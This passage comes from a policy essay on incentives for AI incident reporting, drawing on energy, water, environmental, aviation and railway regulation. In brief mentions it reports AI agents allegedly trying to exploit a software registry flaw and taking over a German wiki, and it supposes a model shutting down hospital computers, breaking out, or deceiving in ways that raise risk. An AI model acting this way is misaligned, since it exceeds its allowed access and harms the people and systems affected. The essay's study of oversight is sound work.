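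The AI Office broke no promise, since it had never offered leniency in return for documents. Silence might not have spared OpenAI an inquiry, because Hugging Face had published its account of the attack before OpenAI came forward. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, which suggests that the Office was not singling out companies for having disclosed something. Another developer might still conclude that a voluntary report leads to more demands, as in the ratchet effect.

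The AI Office also had reason to doubt that OpenAI had told it everything. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that the company had filed no formal report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had revealed the activity and alleged that the agents tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had done harmless tasks there and that it could not confirm the allegation. Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had not notified the Office about the German wiki its agents took over. The Commission has confirmed receiving a report on the wiki but would not say when OpenAI sent it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

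The European rules can create a ratchet within a single incident. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, as described in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a developer reports a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, sends updates every four weeks, and files a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the breach. The first report must also describe the available evidence. Listing excellent logs in it shows the Office what to ask for next, so a developer may prefer a vaguer description.

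The Commission tries to reassure developers by stating in its reporting template that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal thinks it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover the reports, including any trade secrets, but they don't prevent the AI Office from using the reports to enforce the Act.

### When a promise protects negligence

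A regulator may have good reason to break a promise of immunity. Suppose it grants immunity for a report, then reads that managers ignored three warnings before their model shut down a hospital's computers. If it keeps its promise, it protects serious negligence, and other developers learn that they can neglect safety and report it later. But they will also notice if it withdraws the immunity, and learn that the protection fails in the cases where they would need it most.

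The regulator could make an exception for gross negligence, but honest developers would then worry about being wrongly found negligent. If a low-cost developer sees a one-in-ten chance that the regulator will wrongly find it grossly negligent and fine it 50, the deep contract carries an additional expected cost of 5, nearly all of the developer's 5.56 profit. The regulator can reduce this fear by listing in advance the facts that forfeit protection, such as deleted logs or a known fault left unrepaired. It could also protect only the report, so that an enforcer with independent evidence of negligence could still bring a case.

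Binding later governments can also be a mistake. *Regulation in a Political Economy* compares contracts that bind newly elected governments with contracts that don't. The ratchet effect appears when contracts don't bind them and taxation has a crowding-out effect, but social welfare may still be higher than under binding contracts. For example, a government that inherited a ten-year immunity scheme might find that developers' reports had prevented few incidents, and it would want to be able to end the scheme.

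## Evidence from disclosure programmes and contract menus in other industries

Nobody has tried a menu of contracts for incident reports, but Ofgem's menus and a few other schemes test parts of the theory. Ofgem, which regulates Britain's energy networks, began using menus in 2004, so its experience is one of the longest trials of screening on large companies. It later changed one menu after companies had already made their choices.

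### A real menu

A network company knows better than Ofgem what it will need to spend over the next several years. If it persuades Ofgem to allow too much, it can keep part of the difference. Under the information quality incentive, each company submitted a spending forecast, which Ofgem compared with its own estimate of efficient cost. The forecast then determined the company's contract. A low forecast brought an upfront payment and a large share of any savings, but also a large share of any overspending.

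*British Gas Trading Limited* (2015), an appeal decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reproduces the menu for local electricity networks. Part of it appears below, with all amounts as percentages of Ofgem's cost estimate.

| | Forecast 90 | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's share of savings or overspending | 65% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% |
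| Upfront payment | 3.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | −1.8 | −3.9 |
| Total gain if it spends 90 | **8.0** | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Total gain if it spends 100 | 1.5 | **1.7** | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Total gain if it spends 110 | −5.1 | −4.3 | **−4.1** | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Total gain if it spends 120 | −11.6 | −10.3 | −9.6 | **−9.3** | −9.6 |
| Total gain if it spends 130 | −18.1 | −16.3 | −15.1 | −14.3 | **−14.1** |

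In every row, the company does best if its forecast matches what it spends. Suppose a company expects to spend 100, and Ofgem's estimate is also 100. Ofgem set the spending allowance at three quarters of its own estimate plus a quarter of the company's forecast, so a forecast of 130 would raise the allowance to 107.5. The company would then underspend by 7.5 and keep 45 per cent of that, or 3.4. After an upfront charge of 3.9, it would lose about 0.5, whereas an honest forecast of 100 would earn it 1.7.

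The menu separates companies because a larger share of savings is worth more to a company that expects low costs, which is the single-crossing condition again.

But the penalty for exaggeration is small. The figures in the table imply that a forecast wrong by d points costs the company about d²/400, so exaggerating by 10 points costs it 0.25 and by 20 points costs it 1. The gas distribution menu penalised exaggeration even less. In a worked example from Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), a company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million earned only £0.3 million less than if it had forecast correctly.

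### What the companies did

Fourteen local electricity networks took part in the price review that used the menu above. Ofgem accepted four networks' plans early, which earned them an upfront reward of 2.5 per cent of their spending and exempted them from the menu. The other ten, which belonged to five groups, had to resubmit their plans. They cut their proposed spending by £743 million, or about 4 per cent. It is hard to tell how much of this cut was due to the menu, because Ofgem had also just rejected their first plans.

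All five groups still forecast more than Ofgem thought they needed, by 6 to 14 per cent at the draft stage. Their shares of savings were between 53 and 57 per cent, although the menu offered 45 to 65. A single share of 55 per cent would have treated them almost the same as the menu did. This fits the earlier calculation that a menu adds little to one well-chosen contract when companies' costs fall within a narrow range.

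Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) explains why the regulator then dropped the scheme for gas networks and electricity transmission. Companies had systematically forecast more than they spent. The menu was also complex, and people often misunderstood it. Most importantly, the menu worked only if Ofgem's view of costs was independent of the companies' own, and in these industries it was not.

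The table shows how much it matters that Ofgem's estimate is independent of the company's forecast. Suppose Ofgem and the company both expect the company to spend £100 million, but the company forecasts £110 million. If Ofgem's estimate doesn't change, the exaggeration lowers the company's gain from £1.7 million to £1.45 million. If the forecast leads Ofgem to raise its estimate by 1 per cent, the gain rises to about £2.1 million. Exaggerating pays once it raises the estimate by about 0.4 per cent. If Ofgem based its estimate on an average of ten forecasts, one exaggerated forecast could easily raise it by that much.

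Ofgem acknowledged that companies may have spent less than they forecast partly because of real efficiencies, which the scheme was also supposed to encourage, so the gap does not prove that they lied. The timing of the menu also weakened the trial as a test of the theory. Some respondents to Ofgem's consultation complained that it had not published the detailed menu for gas distribution and transmission before companies submitted their plans, and a menu can hardly influence a forecast that a company makes before seeing it. However, Ofgem did not think earlier publication would have solved its problems.

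An AI regulator would have even fewer companies to compare. If it based rewards on each developer's reported legal and staff costs, it would have the same problem as Ofgem. The menu in the running example is less exposed to this problem because it rewards depth of disclosure and doesn't require a cost estimate. But the regulator still needs to know roughly how costs are distributed, and it would get that information mainly from developers too.

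Ofgem's replacement relies more on what the regulator can check. In 2019, Ofgem's working assumption was that companies would keep 50 per cent of savings on costs it could assess independently and 15 per cent of savings on other costs. Two companies objected that this gave the weakest incentives where costs were least certain and good management mattered most. A regulator that paid well for complete incident logs but little for root-cause analysis would face the same objection.

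Ofgem also introduced a separate reward for good business plans. According to Oxera (2025), six of the eight companies in the latest review earned one, and the adjustments ranged from −0.118 to 0.118 percentage points of their return on equity. Ofgem and the companies still disagreed about costs after the menu ended, since Ofgem allowed 85 per cent of the baseline spending that companies requested.

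### Changing the menu afterwards

Ofgem originally announced that an electricity company would receive neither a reward nor a penalty if its forecast matched Ofgem's cost estimate. After companies submitted their plans, Ofgem lowered its estimates to allow for slower growth in input prices and savings from smarter grids. None of the companies still under review would then have earned an upfront reward. Ofgem therefore moved the break-even point from 100% to 102.9% of its estimate, which cost consumers about £290 million.

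British Gas, which bought network services from these companies, appealed. It argued that a reward could not improve plans the companies had already written, and that they would expect similar leniency next time. Ofgem replied that companies would stop providing good forecasts if it could eliminate every reward by changing its method after receiving the forecasts.

The CMA reasoned that the effect on future behaviour depended on what companies could reasonably have expected from the original policy. It accepted that Ofgem could make an adjustment, but partly upheld the complaint about this one. The ruling reduced the companies' revenue by about £105 million, or less than 0.4 per cent, according to Oxera's *Electricity distribution*.

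The change gave every company the same extra percentage, so it did not affect which choice paid best, just as a uniform penalty for silence does not in the running example. But the dispute shows that a regulator can damage trust by being generous as well as by being harsh. A safe harbour for AI incidents would be easier to defend if the regulator set out in advance when it could change the terms and in whose favour.

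### Choices that hardly mattered

Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, introduced a menu for investment spending in its 2009 price review and extended it to total spending in 2014. That year, companies chose from the menu after seeing Ofwat's final cost estimates. Their choices can show whether companies would commit to lower spending in return for a larger share of the savings, but not whether the menu made forecasts more honest, because the choices could no longer influence the estimates.

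Ofwat assigned each company a starting position based on its business plan and let it choose a different one. Ofwat lists 28 choices by 18 companies, 18 for water and ten for wastewater. Companies kept their starting position in 21 of these and moved towards lower spending in the other seven.

Anglian Water's *Future use of menus as part of price setting methodology* (2015) looks at the reasons. Anglian was a regulated company arguing for the end of menus, so it had an interest in the answer, but its arithmetic is easy to check. A company that planned to spend 5 per cent less than Ofwat's estimate would gain 2.53 per cent of that estimate if it chose the contract matching its plan, and 2.50 per cent if it chose the one matching Ofwat's estimate. On an estimate of £1 billion, the difference is £0.3 million. The contract matching its plan would also make the company bear a slightly larger share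 of any overspending if its costs rose.

Even some of the seven changes had little to do with the reward. Two companies told Anglian they had moved to 100 to avoid recalculating other incentives and explaining the new figures to customers.

Anglian also surveyed the regulation managers of all 18 companies, and 12 replied. Eleven rated the menu choice 1 or 2 out of 5 for importance, while ten gave a 4 or 5 to a different incentive, Ofwat's public grading of business plans. Ofwat had not announced the criteria or the size of the financial reward for a high grade, but companies badly wanted to avoid a low grade. AI developers also care about their public standing, so a published grade for the quality of incident reports might influence them more than a small payment. But unlike Ofwat, which could grade every company's plan, an AI regulator can only grade the reports it receives.

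American telephone companies had a clearer choice in 1995, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) offered the largest local carriers three price caps on what they charged long-distance companies for access to their networks. The caps fell by 4.0, 4.7 or 5.3 per cent a year relative to inflation. Carriers that chose either of the first two had to share high profits with customers, while those that chose the third could keep them all. Most took the third. In 1997 the FCC replaced the menu with a single cap that fell by 6.5 per cent a year relative to inflation. It also abolished profit sharing because it believed sharing weakened the incentive to cut costs.

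Theory predicts that companies confident they can cut costs will accept a harder target in return for keeping their profits, and the carriers' choices are consistent with that. When most companies pick the same contract, however, a regulator learns more about whether its targets are too easy than about how the companies differ. The carriers may have seen the tougher 1997 target as an example of the ratchet effect, although the FCC also had new estimates of their productivity.

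### Experiments with hidden costs

Researchers rarely know a regulated company's true costs, so they cannot be sure the company chose the contract meant for it. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning the costs or by measuring what people do after they choose a contract.

Kelsey Jack's *Private Information and the Allocation of Land Use Subsidies in Malawi* (2013) compares two ways of allocating tree-planting contracts. Some landholders won contracts by bidding in an auction, and others received them through a lottery. Over three years, the auction winners kept significantly more trees alive. Selecting landholders by auction reduced the programme's cost per surviving tree by 30 per cent.

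The auction tested the assumption behind contract menus, that people's choices reveal hidden costs, although it was not itself a menu. The landholders who asked for less money were better able to do the work. Their work was also easy to check by counting the surviving trees. If an incident scheme could not check the quality of reports, the lowest bidders might be the developers that planned to do the least.

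Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz tested menus directly in *Do Sellers Offer Menus of Contracts to Separate Buyer Types?* (2015), a laboratory experiment with 954 participants. Sellers made offers to buyers who privately knew whether conditions for trade were good or bad. The results largely agreed with screening theory, but private information sometimes reduced the total gains from trade even when conditions were good, a case in which the theory predicts no loss. That case corresponds to the low-cost developer in the running example, whose depth should stay at 10.

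Other participants turned down contracts that the theory predicted they would accept. In *Optimal Contracts with Team Production and Hidden Information* (2011), Antonio Cabrales and Gary Charness had one person offer one of three menus to a two-person team without knowing the members' types. The teams often rejected the more lopsided menus, even though rejection cost them money. Over time, the participants came close to settling on one of the fairer menus, and team members then chose actions that matched their types.

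The best menu in the running example is lopsided in this sense, because it leaves the high-cost developer with no profit. It also leaves the low-cost developer indifferent between the two contracts, and the water companies' behaviour suggests that an indifferent company may choose whichever is less trouble. If a fifth of low-cost developers took the shallow contract for that reason, the regulator's average payoff would fall from 33.33 to 31.11. Raising the deep reward by 1 would cost the regulator only 0.5 on average, so a small increase would be worthwhile if it persuaded most of those developers to take the deep contract.

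An AI company has lawyers and finance staff to work through its options, so it might make fewer mistakes than a student in a laboratory experiment. But its executives may be more willing to reject a deal that looks unfair, because the sums at stake in one disclosure are small compared with the company's revenue.

### Forgiving companies that report themselves

The largest body of evidence on penalty relief comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 1995 audit policy. A company that finds, discloses and corrects a violation of environmental law can avoid the punitive part of the fine, but the EPA can still take back whatever the company saved by breaking the law.

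The policy has nine conditions. The company must have found the violation through an audit or a similar system, reported it promptly (within 21 days, under the 2000 revision) and come forward before the EPA was likely to find out. It must usually correct the problem within 60 days. Repeated violations and those that caused serious harm do not qualify. A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery gets a 75 per cent reduction instead of full relief.

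The EPA's discount is a modest form of graded reward. It is largest for companies that went looking for violations, whereas California's AI law does not reward searching. The EPA does not vary the discount by how much a company explains about a violation's cause.

Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* compares violations that companies disclosed under the EPA's self-audit policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were minor, and were more likely than the others to involve reporting and paperwork rather than pollution itself.

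The theory of self-reporting would predict mostly minor disclosures if companies were confessing to small violations while hiding large ones, but there are more innocent explanations. Minor violations may be more common, and the policy excludes the most harmful violations. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing what the companies did not disclose. An AI regulator that received reports of hundreds of near misses and no serious incidents would face the same uncertainty.

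Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) uses a dataset of disclosures under the audit policy to examine how enforcement, legal protection, community pressure and facility characteristics affected the decision to disclose. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently been the target of enforcement, such as an inspection, or if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed.

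Both results fit the theory, since recent enforcement makes silence look riskier and immunity reduces the penalties firms risk by reporting. The enforcement result is harder to apply to AI. Factory owners know that inspectors visit plants like theirs, but until the December 2026 audit pledges, AI developers had little reason to expect that an outsider would search their logs.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators shifted inspections away from facilities that had disclosed violations, apparently taking disclosure as a sign of good management. Those facilities did improve their compliance and environmental performance compared with similar ones, so the lighter treatment seems to have been justified. However, the EPA did not choose at random which facilities would disclose, so those that did may already have been planning to improve.

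Lighter oversight may therefore be a less dangerous reward than it first appears, but there are limits. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor compliance record.

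A developer that joins a disclosure scheme the week after a subpoena might thus supply reports without changing much else. Statistical studies like these also need large numbers of facilities. With half a dozen frontier developers, a regulator could not estimate how disclosure affects safety this way and would need to follow individual cases closely.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the other airline. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which does not regulate them, took over collecting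 the reports.

A pilot, controller or mechanic who files a report with the Aviation Safety Reporting System gets two protections. NASA removes details that could identify the reporter, and the FAA does not use the report for enforcement. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it may still record a finding against the person, but it waives the fine or suspension under certain conditions:

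- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person filed the report within ten days of the event or of learning about it.

These conditions address several problems that arise for an AI safe harbour. A pilot cannot use a report to excuse a deliberate act, and cannot rely on immunity year after year. The waiver covers only events that did not end in an accident, so the protection is strongest for near misses.

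Wei and Heim (2026) report in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that the system had received more than two million reports by 2023. That averages over 40,000 a year. They describe it as the gold standard for voluntary reporting and note that it has revealed hazards that no other source had detected.

Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System do not show how common each hazard is. NASA warns users of the database that reporting is voluntary and that most of the reported information is unverified. Reports may increase because flying has become more dangerous, or only because more pilots fear enforcement action and want the penalty waiver. The waiver encourages reports about events that could bring a penalty, so hazards that break no rule may be underrepresented.

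NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System provides evidence on the effect of immunity and confidentiality, but not on menus, because a three-line report earns the same waiver as a detailed one. Its analysts can telephone the reporter if they need more. That works because a pilot's account takes little time to write and contains no trade secrets, but a telephone call would not produce a root-cause analysis of an AI breakout.

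The reporters are also individuals, while most of the AI proposals discussed so far involve reports by companies. An AI version could accept confidential reports from engineers, who may see near misses that managers never disclose. As with reports by companies, though, removing names would offer less protection than in aviation.

### The railway copy

The Federal Railroad Administration modelled its Confidential Close Call Reporting System on the aviation programme and also uses NASA to collect the reports. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, according to a 2022 government review cited by Wei and Heim. Some companies withdrew because they thought the system was ineffective.

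A pilot can send NASA a report without the airline's agreement, but a railway worker can take part only if the employer has joined. The participation constraint therefore applies to the company, which may see more risk than benefit in having its employees report their mistakes. A neutral collector and a promise of confidentiality were evidently not enough to overcome this reluctance.

Wei and Heim add that the FAA involved the industry early in designing its system and worked with labour unions on another of its reporting programmes. AI companies have almost no unions. Competition also makes them reluctant to share technical details. Close ties between regulator and industry could raise fears of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees.

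A voluntary pool for AI incidents could easily end up like the railway scheme. The AI industry has one advantage, since a regulator needs to persuade only a few companies to cover most frontier development. But this also means that one refusal would leave a large gap.

### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They classified each system by features such as its purpose, who reports to whom, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens after a report. This comparison can show which features tend to occur together, but not how many more reports a particular feature would produce.

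Researchers have found that few reporting systems try both to learn from failures and to punish those responsible. Fining people based on their reports discourages reporting, but a scheme that never punishes anyone cannot hold companies to account. Most industries therefore run separate systems. Compulsory reports usually cover serious harm and go to a regulator. Voluntary reports more often cover near misses and may go to a body without enforcement powers.

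This separation is a rough form of screening by event instead of by company. The regulator does not need to know anyone's disclosure costs, and no single menu has to serve two purposes. But someone has to decide which system an event belongs in, and companies have an interest in that decision.

Evidence from data-breach laws suggests that companies act on their interest in withholding reports. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Aniket Kesari, who found that compulsory reporting to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1 per cent. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw complaints about data breaches fall by 13.1 per cent. Car manufacturers similarly exploited vague rules by denying that faults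 were safety defects, and in one case the manufacturer later recalled cars for the same fault.

California's AI law leaves comparable room for interpretation. A developer deciding whether its model's deception "materially" increased catastrophic risk can conclude that it did not, and so avoid reporting it, without falsifying anything. Experience with data breaches suggests that clearer definitions could produce more reports than larger rewards would, at least for events a company already knows about.

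Near misses could supply far more data than serious incidents. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm, and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. Another estimate put near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a regulator that collects only those involving death or injury will have very little to learn from. A regulator that also collects near misses could not expect a full root-cause analysis of each one, and would have to choose a sample or ask for short notices first.

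Several sources can make up for what one reporter leaves out. A longer version of Wei and Heim (2025) describes a study which estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. One system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added information to another 7 per cent that others had already made. Many AI near misses, however, have no outside witness, whereas pilots, airports and controllers may all notice a bird strike.

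Legal protection matters in these industries too, though some of the evidence comes from what people say they would do. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies that expect litigation sometimes deliberately keep fewer records, which makes any later reporting duty less useful.

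The most worrying response from AI developers may be not to create logs at all. An audit can still catch a company that conceals its logs, and a better reward might persuade it to share them, but neither will help if the logs were never created. The federal guidance on tamper-resistant logs is voluntary, so a developer worried about lawsuits can ignore it.
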